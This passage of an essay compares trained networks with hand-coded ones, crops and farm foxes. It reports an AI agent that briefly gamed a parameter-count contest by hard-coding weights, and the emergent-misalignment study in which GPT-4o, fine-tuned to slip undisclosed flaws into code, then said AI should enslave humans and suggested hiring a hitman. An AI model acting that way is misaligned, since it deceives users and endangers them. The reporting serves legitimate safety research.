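Gromov then trained the same kind of network from random weights, and gradient descent found roughly the same solution, with periodic weights whose shifts nearly obeyed the same rule. The trained network needed fewer units than the handwritten one for perfect accuracy, because training set the shifts better than random choice did. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar match for sums of four numbers. The same architecture can also learn to multiply on a clock face, but Gromov had no formula for the weights that do this.

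A public contest called AdderBoard compares the sizes of hand-coded and trained networks that add ten-digit numbers. It began when its organiser, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that did this with at least 99 percent accuracy. The agents produced networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* includes a guess that 100 or fewer would be enough if one worked out what attention had to accomplish. By April 2026, the smallest hand-coded network on the leaderboard had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had by then described a trained network with 57.

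Zarechnev calls the difference in size between trained and hand-coded networks the "discoverability gap", meaning the extra parameters needed when the solution isn't known in advance. A hand-coded network only has to work, but gradient descent must also be able to reach a trained one from random starting weights. Zarechnev put the trained network at 1.43 times the size of the best hand-coded ones, which then had about 40 parameters. It is nearly six times the size of a hand-coded network with 10 parameters.

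These parameter counts depend on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a parameter once even if the network reuses it, and does not count fixed positional encodings. In October 2026, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that an AI agent had built an adder with 5 parameters. At one point the agent had seemed to reach one parameter, but only by rewriting four weights as constants in the program.

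The contest's two categories are also not fully separate. Seven of the 21 hand-coded entries list AI tools used to build them. And although gradient descent set all 57 of Zarechnev's parameters, it did so within limits a person had chosen. Zarechnev required the ten digits to lie on an arc of a circle, which takes three numbers to describe, instead of letting training place them anywhere. An earlier version allowed an ellipse, but training made it so nearly circular (a ratio of 1.005) that Zarechnev wrote the circle into the architecture. Zarechnev took another constraint from a hand-coded adder.

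### Training a network to be readable

People can also constrain training to make the resulting network easier to read, for example by training it in a form that they can convert into a program. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports that the best networks of this type sorted and counted perfectly but got only 2.73 percent of addition answers entirely right.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a looser constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after each step of gradient descent, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could connect to only a few others. The researchers chose how many connections to keep, but which ones survived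 and how strong they were resulted from training.

To measure the benefit of this, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it accurate. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which type it is, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

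A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because they looked simple. One tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, which is almost the same operation as the `frac_prevs` that Weiss and colleagues used in a hand-written program for checking brackets. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the network would misjudge nesting depth in long lists, and it did. Similarly capable dense networks made the same mistake. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models.

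Among models with the same total number of parameters, the sparser ones were easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making the whole model larger improved both readability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, far fewer than even GPT-2 has. They describe sparse models as "extremely inefficient" to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models.

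### Two identical networks

Lindner and colleagues point out that training could in principle arrive at the weights of their compiled models. Suppose a training run on examples of letter-counting produced exactly the same weights as Tracr did. The two networks would give the same outputs and respond in the same way to any edit. A person would have designed the workings of only one, but that may not make them different kinds of thing.

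Philosophers have debated a similar question using "swamp cases", which go back to Donald Davidson. In one that Juvshik discusses, lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and its atoms happen to form an exact duplicate of a 2006 Honda Civic. Juvshik denies that the duplicate is a car, because he holds that an artifact must result from someone's intention to make it. Muhammad Khalidi finds it obvious that a canoe or a shoe could have materialised on a planet that never had intelligent beings, which would mean that a thing can be a shoe or a car whatever its history.

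Juvshik's main reply is that the case is too strange for intuitions about it to be reliable, so we should settle on the best theory of ordinary artifacts and accept whatever it implies about this case. David Lewis, borrowing a phrase from David Armstrong, called this approach "spoils to the victor". Juvshik also suggests why people might wrongly think the object is a car. Its shape could mislead them, just as people once took jadeite and nephrite for one mineral because they look alike. Its complexity makes it seem designed. People who imagine the object also tend to imagine driving it away, which might turn it into a car.

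These replies work less well for networks. It is not especially strange for a trained network and a handwritten one to be identical, at least when they are small. Gradient descent brings the weight in the one-parameter model y = wx so close to 3 that, after rounding, the computer may store exactly the number a person would have typed. The comparison with minerals also fails, because jadeite and nephrite turned out to have different structures, while two identical files have no hidden difference to find.

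In another way, though, the networks are an easier case for Juvshik than the car. The makers of both networks wanted a letter-counter and got one, so both networks are artifacts of that kind. Their parts are harder to classify, because someone intended the compiled network to have a layer that averages `is_x`, and nobody intended this for the trained one. If Juvshik's condition also applies to parts, the layer is an artifact in the compiled network but not in the trained one, even though examining the two files could not show which is which.

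What a network computes, and what would happen if someone changed a weight, depend only on the weights and the program that runs them. For these purposes, a network with hand-written weights and a trained one are the same type of object with different histories. History does matter for some other kinds of things. Many biologists and philosophers define species by ancestry, and a perfect counterfeit banknote is still a counterfeit because a banknote's value depends on who issued it.

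The compiled and trained files also differ in what their owners know about them. The owner of the compiled file has the source code and a label for each of the 14 numbers, while the owner of the trained file may have only test results. If they compare files and find that they match, the second owner learns how the trained network works, though nothing in it has changed. A written network can still be hard to read. Lindner and colleagues note that someone could obscure a compiled model by rotating its coordinates, which mixes the labelled numbers together. Gao and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, are fairly easy to read even though they were grown.

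Being grown is therefore a fact about how a network was made, and it comes in degrees. How much of the procedure people left for training to determine is a better measure of the degree than the share of parameters that training set. Gradient descent set all the parameters of Zarechnev's model, but the design left little for it to determine. In Lindner and colleagues' sorting model, training just one matrix changed how the model worked. By the better measure, the sparse transformers are nearly as grown as Llama, since nobody specified how they should close a string or count brackets.

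## Maize, seedless grapes and categories between nature and artifact

Farmers were producing crops whose inner workings nobody had designed long before anyone trained a neural network, and maize is among the best studied of these crops. It is a good test of the claim that networks are grown, because philosophers have long argued about whether crops are artifacts, and because a maize plant grows in a sense that a network may not.

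### How farmers made maize

Maize descends from teosinte, a wild grass that people in southwestern Mexico began to domesticate about 9,000 years ago. A teosinte plant has many long branches. Its ears are about the length of a finger and carry five to twelve kernels, each inside a hard case. Ripe ears fall apart and scatter. A maize plant usually has a single stalk with one or two large ears, each with several hundred bare kernels that stay attached when ripe.

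To estimate how many genes account for the difference, the geneticist George Beadle crossed the two plants and then bred the hybrids with one another. If a single gene were responsible, a quarter of the second generation would inherit the maize version from both parents. With n genes, the share would be (1/4)ⁿ. Beadle grew 50,000 second-generation plants and found that about one in 500 looked like maize, and about as many looked like teosinte. That falls between the figures for four genes (1 in 256) and five (1 in 1,024). Geneticists have since found signs of selection at hundreds of places in the genome, but a few genes have very large effects.

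One of these is tb1 (short for "teosinte branched1"), which limits the growth of side branches. In maize, a piece of DNA inserted some distance from the gene makes it about twice as active, so the plant puts its resources into one stalk. That insertion was already there at least 10,000 years before domestication, so farmers spread a variant they did not create. Another gene, tga1 ("teosinte glume architecture1"), controls the hard case. A change to one amino acid in the protein it encodes leaves the kernel bare.

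The farmers who brought this about knew nothing of genes, but they could look at ears, taste kernels and decide which to sow. Some of the selection was unintentional. Farmers who carried ripe ears home left behind the kernels that had already dropped, so the next year's seed came mostly from plants whose kernels stayed attached.

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a definite new form, from unconscious selection, in which people breed from the best they have. Someone who owns pointers, for instance, breeds from the best of them and permanently alters the breed without intending to. Darwin also described two flocks of Leicester sheep that had come to look like different varieties, although their owners had bred both purely from the same stock for over fifty years.

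The archaeobotanist Robert Spengler thinks that people still overestimate how deliberate domestication was. On Eat This Podcast (2025), he described domestication as an evolutionary process and cultivation as a cultural one, consisting of what people do to maintain a population of plants or animals. Cultivation often leads to domestication, but not always. Saying that people "domesticated" a plant suggests that they set out to do so. If Spengler is right, early maize does not easily fit the standard definition of an artifact, which requires intentional production. The first farmers presumably intended to have food the next year, and the new kind of plant was an unintended result.

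### What a breeder controls

Methodical breeders can predict how far a population will shift without identifying a single gene. They use the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The response, R, is the average of their offspring minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, which are the ones parents pass on dependably.

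Suppose the ears in a field average 100 grams, the breeder picks parents averaging 120, and the heritability is 0.4. Then S is 20, R is 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the next generation's ears should average 108 grams. The other 12 grams of the parents' advantage came from factors such as better soil, or from combinations of genes that broke up in the next generation. The calculation assumes that the breeder chose both parents. Wind carries maize pollen across the whole field, so a farmer who only saves seed from the best ears selects the mothers but not the fathers. The parents then average 110 grams, and the response halves to 4 grams.

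In 1896, four years before biologists rediscovered Mendel's work on inheritance, the chemist Cyril Hopkins began selecting maize for oil at the University of Illinois. He analysed a few kernels from each ear and planted the ears with the most oil. The kernels started at about 5 percent oil. Later researchers continued the experiment, and after a hundred generations the kernels contained more than 20 percent. Geneticists have since linked oil content to around 50 regions of the genome, most with small effects.

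Hopkins chose the criterion and the measurement and decided which ears to plant. His procedure did not specify which of those regions should change or how a kernel should make more oil. Developers of a network also choose a criterion without specifying how the network should meet it, but gradient descent computes a change for every parameter, which no breeder could do for genes.

### Where the change comes from

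Aristotle's distinction between nature and craft puts maize on one side and a plough on the other. In the *Physics*, a natural thing has within itself a source of its own movement and rest. Animals, plants and the elements are natural in this sense, while a bed or a coat is not. A bed can burn or rot, but it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Aristotle borrows an illustration from the sophist Antiphon, who said that if you buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, you would get a tree and not another bed.

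A buried ear of maize can grow into more maize, so the plant passes Aristotle's test for a natural thing, whatever people have done to its ancestors. Craft may still have played a part, because Aristotle recognised that craft can bring about things other than artifacts, as when a doctor restores health by helping the patient's body heal itself. Farming seems similar to medicine, except that over thousands of years farmers have also changed how the plant grows.

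Willem Fourie applies the same test to AI in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* and concludes that AI systems are artifacts, though complex ones. An oak feeds itself, grows and reproduces, and these ends come from its own nature. A bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it for that. Fourie places AI systems with the bed because people impose the systems' ends through design, training and deployment. The systems may contain feedback loops and even modify themselves, but in Fourie's view they operate within constraints that people impose.

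The source of change in a trained network seems to be external. Gradient descent changes the parameters during training, and afterward they stay fixed no matter how many questions the network answers. The network has no metabolism and no means of making another network. If its developers resume training, the change again comes from outside.

The network does contribute something to how it changes, because the size and direction of each change depend on the parameters it already has. A block of marble contributes to its carving in the same way, since its cracks affect where the next chip will come off. Fourie's classification would be harder to defend for a system that collected its own data and ran its own training without anyone having arranged for it to do so. Such a system would at least have an inner source of change, even if people had built it.

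The other half of Aristotle's distinction, that the form of a crafted thing comes from its maker's mind, fits trained networks less well. Fourie says that people impose the end, but they do so only as Hopkins imposed an oil content, by rewarding whatever scored well. So maize and trained networks both fall outside Aristotle's account of craft. Maize has its own source of change, though it owes part of its form to people, while a network has no source of change of its own but did not get its form from anyone's mind.

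### Seedless grapes

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that philosophers can draw any useful line between natural things and artifacts. In *Seedless Grapes* (2007), he begins by observing that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at once.

A seedless grape starts to develop normally, though it looks like a purely human product. According to Macquarie University's *White grapes and seedless grapes*, pollen fertilises the flower and the fruit begins to grow, but then the embryos abort, leaving tiny specks where the seeds would have been. Breeders who want to cross two seedless varieties have to remove the embryos before they abort and raise them in tissue culture. If the biological function of fruit is to spread seeds, it is hard to see how a seedless grape could benefit the plant.

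Sperber answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that fruit spreads a plant by attracting animals that eat it. Seedless grapes attract people, who spread the vine by taking cuttings. The fruit therefore still performs its biological function by performing its cultural one, which is to please the people who eat it. The reverse also holds, because the grapes please people by being sweet and juicy, as fruit must be to attract animals. Sperber finds no boundary between the two functions.

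The other two conditions in the standard definition are also problematic. Intention comes in degrees, as with the garden path, and so does modification. If you bring a shell home to use as a paperweight, you might count washing it as modification, or only polishing it. A stone used as a hammer gradually becomes round, and even the first blow knocks off fragments. Sperber concludes that nobody can usefully define "artifact" as a theoretical term, and that the social sciences can do without it. In *Natürliche Artefakte* ("Natural Artifacts"), Heynkes argues from biology that once things people have made reproduce and evolve, they are not fundamentally different from natural objects.

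A category can be useful even if its boundaries are gradual. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but the difference still matters. Preston (2022) makes this criticism of Sperber in *The Artifact Problem*, arguing that philosophers of science have had to accept that biological categories also shade into one another, but have not abandoned them for that reason. Preston nevertheless reaches Sperber's conclusion for a different reason. Biologists use several concepts of species, some based on interbreeding and others on ancestry, because different questions call for different concepts. Many philosophers therefore doubt that a single category of species underlies them. Preston argues that the same is true of artifacts, so there are several useful concepts but no good reason to believe in one overarching category.

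Sperber's argument about function does not carry over to trained networks, because it depends on biological functions merging with the functions people give things, and a network has only the second kind. People copy a useful model's file much as they take cuttings from a good vine, but a cutting grows its own roots, and the sweetness of grapes attracted animals before anyone farmed them. Nothing in a language model has a function that predates human use. Networks do form a different continuum, based on how much of the finished network its makers specified, with Tracr's letter-counter at one end and Llama near the other.

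Preston's argument is more relevant to networks. Deciding who should answer for a model's behaviour requires knowing who made it and for what purpose, while predicting that behaviour requires knowing what it was trained on and what training rewarded. Deciding whether the network is an artifact would help little with either task. Still, the category is hard to avoid entirely. In *Artefacts and Living Artefacts*, Siipi (2003) points out that several arguments in bioethics rely on the concept, so anyone who abandons it would have to restate or drop those arguments.

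### Categories in between

Other philosophers have responded to the continuum by adding categories. Risto Hilpinen borrows the term "naturefact" for a natural object that people use without modifying it. In an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that a naturefact becomes an artifact when someone modifies it to make it more useful. Teosinte gathered from the wild would be a naturefact, and a modern maize variety would be an artifact. It is hard to say when the change happened, because thousands of generations separate the two and each differed little from the one before. Randall Dipert's series of instruments, tools and artifacts has the same problem, since it also depends on when modification starts. His last step, which requires that makers intend other people to recognise the thing as a tool, is even harder to locate in the history of maize.

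Unlike crops, neural networks never had a wild form that people could gather. Before training, a network is a useless set of random numbers that people generated in order to train it.

Hilpinen's idea of degrees of authorship is more helpful. He counts a person as the author of an artifact only if its existence and some of its properties depend on that person's intentions, and this dependence can be stronger or weaker. The thirteenth-century philosopher Bonaventure ranked makers of books in this way. A scribe copies a text without changing it, a compiler combines other people's texts, a commentator adds explanations to them, and an author writes mainly his own words. Both the scribe and the author intentionally produce a book, but the scribe decides almost nothing about what it says.

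Like the scribe, Llama's developers were necessary for their product to exist but settled very little of its inner detail. But an earlier author's intentions determined the scribe's text, whereas none of the people who wrote Llama's training documents intended the procedures that training extracted from them. Hilpinen also notes that an artifact always has many more properties than its maker intended. In a network, these unintended properties include nearly everything that makes it work, while most of a hammer's, such as the exact grain of the handle, make little difference to what it does.

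Archaeologists and anthropologists mostly avoid the problem by talking about "material culture", which covers anything that people make or use. It includes a flint scraper, the chips left over from shaping it, and a sharp shell used without modification. Archaeologists study the chips because they show how the toolmaker worked. Preston, who wrote *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, favours this broader notion.

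The broader notion of material culture includes both intended and unintended things, so it covers a network's unintended procedures, which fit neither the definition of an artifact nor Hilpinen's class of residue. But it also groups Llama with maize, hammers and seashells, so it cannot help explain how Llama differs from them. Ruby's comparison of AI with wheat and horses, from December 2026, has the same strength and weakness because it rests on a similarly broad definition of technology. The comparison works well as a reminder that people can rely on things they did not design in detail, but it leaves out how horses differ from AI in that they eat, heal and bear foals whether or not anyone has plans for them.

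### Artifacts and artifact kinds

Suppose a cob falls off a trailer at harvest and one of its kernels sprouts the next spring. Nobody planted the seedling or wanted it there, but it is still maize, a kind of plant that exists only because of farming. Such cases raise the question of whether an individual plant has to be an artifact to belong to an artifact kind.

Ludger Jansen argues that it does not. In *Artefact Kinds Need Not Be Kinds of Artefacts*, he blames the usual assumption on a narrow diet of examples, all of them inanimate objects. According to Jansen, whether a particular thing is artificial and whether it belongs to an artifact kind are separate matters, so there are four possible combinations:

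- an artificial member of an artifact kind, such as a hammer;
- a non-artificial member of a natural kind, such as a wild wolf;
- a non-artificial member of an artifact kind, such as the stray maize seedling;
- an artificial member of a natural kind, such as water that a chemist makes by burning hydrogen.

Jansen's conclusion depends on living things that people have made artificial and that then reproduce by themselves. Trained networks do not reproduce by themselves, so somebody deliberately produced every one of them, including each copy of the file. A computer worm is closer to the maize seedling than any language model is, because the worm makes most of its copies itself.

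The fourth combination may be more useful for networks. GPT-2 and the vision networks that Olah studied are artifacts as wholes, but their inner parts have been hard to classify because nobody intended them. Some of the parts in vision networks detect curves, and animals' visual systems contain cells that respond to curves too. If curve detectors are a natural kind, found wherever something learns to see, then those in a vision network are artificial members of that kind, whether or not anyone intended them. That would explain why the same elements recur in networks trained by different people. But it would first have to be shown that a cell and a handful of parameters can belong to one kind, and Jansen's distinction does not show this.

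### Biofacts

Crops and livestock have also prompted their own category, the biofact. In *Zur Medialität der Samenbank* ("On the Mediality of the Seed Bank"), the philosopher Nicole Karafyllis (2019) describes biofacts as things that grow themselves, but no longer of themselves. A plant does its own growing, but it grows in a particular place, at a particular time and in a particular form because of people.

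Karafyllis builds on a 1908 example from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who compared a gardener turning the hard, inedible wild pear into a sweet one with a shipbuilder turning a trunk into a mast. Simmel called only the gardener's work cultivation, because it brings out possibilities dormant in the tree, whereas no tree tends towards the form of a mast. Karafyllis argues that modern techniques blur this contrast, because plant breeders and genetic engineers now impose outside purposes on a plant's own tendencies.

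Zachmann and Karafyllis (2017), in *Pflanzliche Biofakte* ("Plant Biofacts"), describe how growth becomes a way of manufacturing things. One of their examples is hybrid maize. Breeders cross two inbred lines to get a uniform, high-yielding crop, but the offspring of that crop vary widely, so farmers buy new seed every year. The plants look as natural as any others in the field and show no sign of the technique. Zachmann and Karafyllis add that people who work with such crops can shape only the conditions in which the plants grow, not the growth itself.

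That last description could have come from Amodei or Olah, and it is the best reason for calling trained networks biofacts. Simmel's contrast between gardening and shipbuilding adds some support, because training a network from random numbers fits neither. Random numbers have no tendency to become a language model, and the developers have no design for one to impose on them. Post-training is more like gardening, since it often draws out abilities the pretrained model already had.

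However, Karafyllis argues that growing and living cannot be reduced to information, data, genes or systems. A network's parameters are only data, so calling the network a biofact would mean rejecting the view of life on which Karafyllis based the concept. Zachmann and Karafyllis also mention that another philosopher, Hans Poser, considers metabolism, growth and self-regulation the marks of a biofact. A network has no metabolism, and it grows only figuratively, since training usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Zachmann and Karafyllis use a separate word, "cyberfacts", for the products of computing built into everyday surroundings, and they note only a structural parallel between these and crops in controlled environments.

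Biofacts and language models also differ in what is hidden. Growth covers up the technique in a biofact, so a shopper cannot tell a hybrid from an old variety. A language model's technical origin is obvious, but people have trouble finding the procedure it follows.

Anyone can store a trained network exactly by copying a file, but seed banks have to keep their collections alive. Staff dry the seeds and keep them in jars at −18 °C, in what Karafyllis calls an eternal winter. The seeds still age, so every few decades staff have to sow them, let the plants flower and collect a fresh harvest. Cocoa and castor seeds can lose the ability to sprout within a year. For plants kept as living tissue, curators use liquid nitrogen, but it took over twenty years to develop a reliable method for potatoes, and there was still none for grapevines when Karafyllis was writing.

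"Biofact" therefore works better as an analogy for trained networks than as a category for them. The analogy holds for how the structure came about, but it misleads people if they expect the finished network to behave like a living thing. Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus observed that cultivated plants can run wild again if people neglect them, and a farmer who stops selecting will slowly lose a variety to stray pollen and chance. A neglected network keeps the same parameters it had when training ended. If its answers get worse, either someone has changed it or people are asking it different things.

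## Farm foxes, fine-tuned models and traits nobody selected

A breeder who selects for one trait usually changes others as well. Like Darwin, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev noticed that many domestic animals share features that are rare in the wild, such as white patches, floppy ears, curled tails and long breeding seasons. He suspected that all of them followed from selection for tameness, and in 1959 he began testing the idea on silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox farmed for fur. Researchers have since found a similar effect in language models, where training on one narrow task changed how the models answered unrelated questions.

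### Breeding for tameness alone

Belyaev worked in Novosibirsk, Siberia, and started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first forty years of the experiment, which Lyudmila Trut led after Belyaev's death. Every month, from the age of one month to six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers then sorted the foxes into classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people. Typically only 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females went on to breed.

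The foxes got no training and little contact with people, so that any gain in tameness would be inherited. In the early 1960s the team also gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between mothers that reacted differently to people. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes responded to an experimenter.

By the sixth generation the researchers had to add a class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. The elite made up 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation and 35 percent by the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and 45,000 foxes, they made up 70 to 80 percent of the selected population. Trut counts 58 generations of selection by early 2017 in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

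The team compared the tame foxes with farmed foxes not selected for tameness, and also bred a separate aggressive line. Ordinary farmed pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but the tame pups did so at nine weeks or later. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' blood levels of corticosteroids, a type of stress hormone, were little more than half those of the control group, and by about the thirtieth generation they had halved again. The tame foxes also matured about a month earlier and had one more pup per litter on average.

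Their bodies changed too. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails, and after 15 to 20 generations some foxes had shorter legs and tails, underbites or overbites. Trut and a colleague found that the gene behind a white star on the face delays the embryo's future pigment cells by about two days as they move into the skin, and the late cells may die. Belyaev thought such delays explained the whole pattern of changes. In his view, the genes behind tameness also regulate hormones and brain chemistry early in life, so selecting for tameness would disturb the timing of development throughout the body.

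### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the experiment's foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people began farming foxes in the 1880s. Many retellings instead have the experiment starting with wild foxes. Breeders on the island deliberately selected for white markings. Some of the Canadian foxes had floppy ears as adults, and a 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, holding a calm farm fox. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia.

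This matters because biologists had treated the Siberian foxes as the best evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that selection for tameness brings about. Lord and colleagues proposed three conditions for including a trait in the syndrome. It should appear, or quickly become more common, when selection for tameness begins. It should be more common in the selected population than in the unselected one. And within the selected population, tamer individuals should be more likely to have it. They compiled these figures for the foxes:

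| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Seen earlier on Prince Edward Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

No trait met all three conditions, partly because nobody had published data on the third. The famous floppy ears were very rare in both groups. Curled tails were more common in the selected foxes, but foxes raise their tails when excited, so the difference may reflect how these foxes feel about people. Their longer breeding seasons may have a similar explanation, since stress suppresses breeding in captivity and the selected foxes were less stressed.

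White patches show the largest difference, but Lord and colleagues argue that chance could have produced it. In a small population, a gene variant can become common just because a few carriers happen to leave many offspring. These foxes had passed through at least three such bottlenecks: on Prince Edward Island, on the way to Russia and at the start of the experiment. Trut's team brought in foxes from commercial farms to limit inbreeding, which would have slowed this drift but doesn't rule it out.

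Trut had considered whether the new traits were by-products of strong selection that would have appeared whatever the team selected for. She answered that the traits should then depend on which mutations the founders carried. If Belyaev had started with 130 foxes from North America, for example, their descendants should have ended up with completely different novelties. In fact, his foxes were of North American descent. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), which Trut co-wrote, examined maternally inherited mitochondrial DNA in 369 foxes from ten farm populations. Every variant was North American, and most were consistent with eastern Canadian ancestry.

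The critique drew several replies, including *Straw Foxes* (2020) by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), by Dominic Wright and others, argues that the three conditions are too strict and that domestic animals do share a small core of traits, but accepts that there is little evidence for pleiotropy (one gene affecting several traits) as the cause. Lord, Larson and Karlsson respond in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that even the shared core is doubtful, because many studies compare domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. For instance, the Przewalski horses used to represent wild horses descend from early domestic horses. The two sides are partly arguing about a definition. But the claim that matters for the comparison with networks is that selecting for tameness produced the other traits, and neither side thinks the evidence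 for a genetic link is strong.

Later work supports parts of Belyaev's account. *Red fox genome assembly identifies genomic regions* (Kukekova, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) compared tame, aggressive and ordinary farmed foxes and found 103 regions of the genome that selection for behaviour may have affected. One contains SorCS1, a gene involved in the connections between brain cells, although Anna Kukekova cautioned in a University of Illinois article that "tameness isn't associated with a single gene". There is less support for his account of the bodily changes. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that the skulls of wild foxes differ more from those of either farmed group than the two farmed groups differ from each other. The samples were small, but the result suggests that much of the change in skull shape happened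 before 1959.

Some researchers still defend the original conclusion. *The domestication of the larynx* describes doglike traits as widespread among the tame foxes, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages in the table. It also notes that researchers repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats and again saw changes they had not selected for. But those changes were in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry, which are closely related to tameness. Geneticists searching for the genomic regions responsible for tameness and white spots in such rats found that the two traits were not associated.

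### How selection on one trait moves another

Geneticists can calculate how far an unselected trait should shift. The breeder's equation gives the response in the trait that the breeder selects. A related formula gives the correlated response, CR, in a second trait:

CR = i · h(X) · h(Y) · r(G) · σ(Y)

X is the selected trait and Y is the other one. The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average in X, measured in standard deviations. h(X) and h(Y) are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r(G), runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the inherited effects on X and Y vary together. σ(Y) is the standard deviation of Y in the population.

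Suppose that i = 1.4, h(X) = 0.6, h(Y) = 0.5, r(G) = 0.5 and σ(Y) = 10. Selection then moves X by i · h(X) = 0.84 genetic standard deviations. Half of that, 0.42, carries over to Y because the genetic correlation is 0.5. One genetic standard deviation of Y is h(Y) · σ(Y) = 5 units, so Y shifts by 0.42 × 5 = 2.1 units in a generation, although nobody selected on it.

The first two numbers are close to those for the foxes. Breeding from the top 20 percent of a large population gives an intensity of 1.4, and if the 35 percent that Trut's team attributed to genes is the heritability of tameness, h(X) is 0.59. Selection among males was much stricter, at an intensity of about 2. The r(G) between tameness and white patches is unknown. If it is zero, even very strict selection for tameness will not make white patches more common, except by chance, and if it is negative, they will become rarer.

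A genetic correlation can arise from pleiotropy or from linkage, in which genes for two traits lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. In effect, Belyaev's hypothesis is that r(G) between tameness and many bodily traits is well above zero. Lord and colleagues' third condition, that tamer individuals should be more likely to have a trait, is a rough test of this and the one for which nobody had published the data.

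### Training a model to write insecure code

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. In February 2025, researchers reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) present this experiment and later results in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

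The training set paired 6,000 requests for help with code with responses that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests it had not seen. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original never did. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. With the more capable GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50 percent, while weaker models barely showed the effect.

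Betley and colleagues compared this model with three others:

- one that they trained in much the same way, but on secure code;
- one that they trained to comply with harmful requests;
- one that they trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. The last is the most informative, because only the reason for writing the code had changed, not the code itself. The researchers therefore think the misalignment depends on the intent the examples imply. An assistant is behaving maliciously if it slips security flaws into a stranger's program without saying so, but not if it supplies them for a class.

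The effect also occurs with training data that contains no code. The researchers instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without those instructions. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question's format resembled the training data. Other groups produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, with up to 40 percent of answers misaligned.

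Companies' safety training might have caused the problem by teaching models to distinguish good conduct from bad. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that had only been through pretraining. It also became misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code, but not on secure code. They warn against reading much into the exact rates, because this model answered everything in code, which sometimes made it hard to tell a hostile answer from an insecure program.

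### Shared features inside the model

The leading explanation is that many kinds of bad conduct depend on the same internal features. A feature is a pattern in the numbers passing through a model's layers that goes with a recognisable theme. Betley and colleagues describe work by Miles Wang and others at OpenAI, who found that training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers found directions in these numbers that they could add or subtract to make a model more or less misaligned. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the directions changed the model's conduct.

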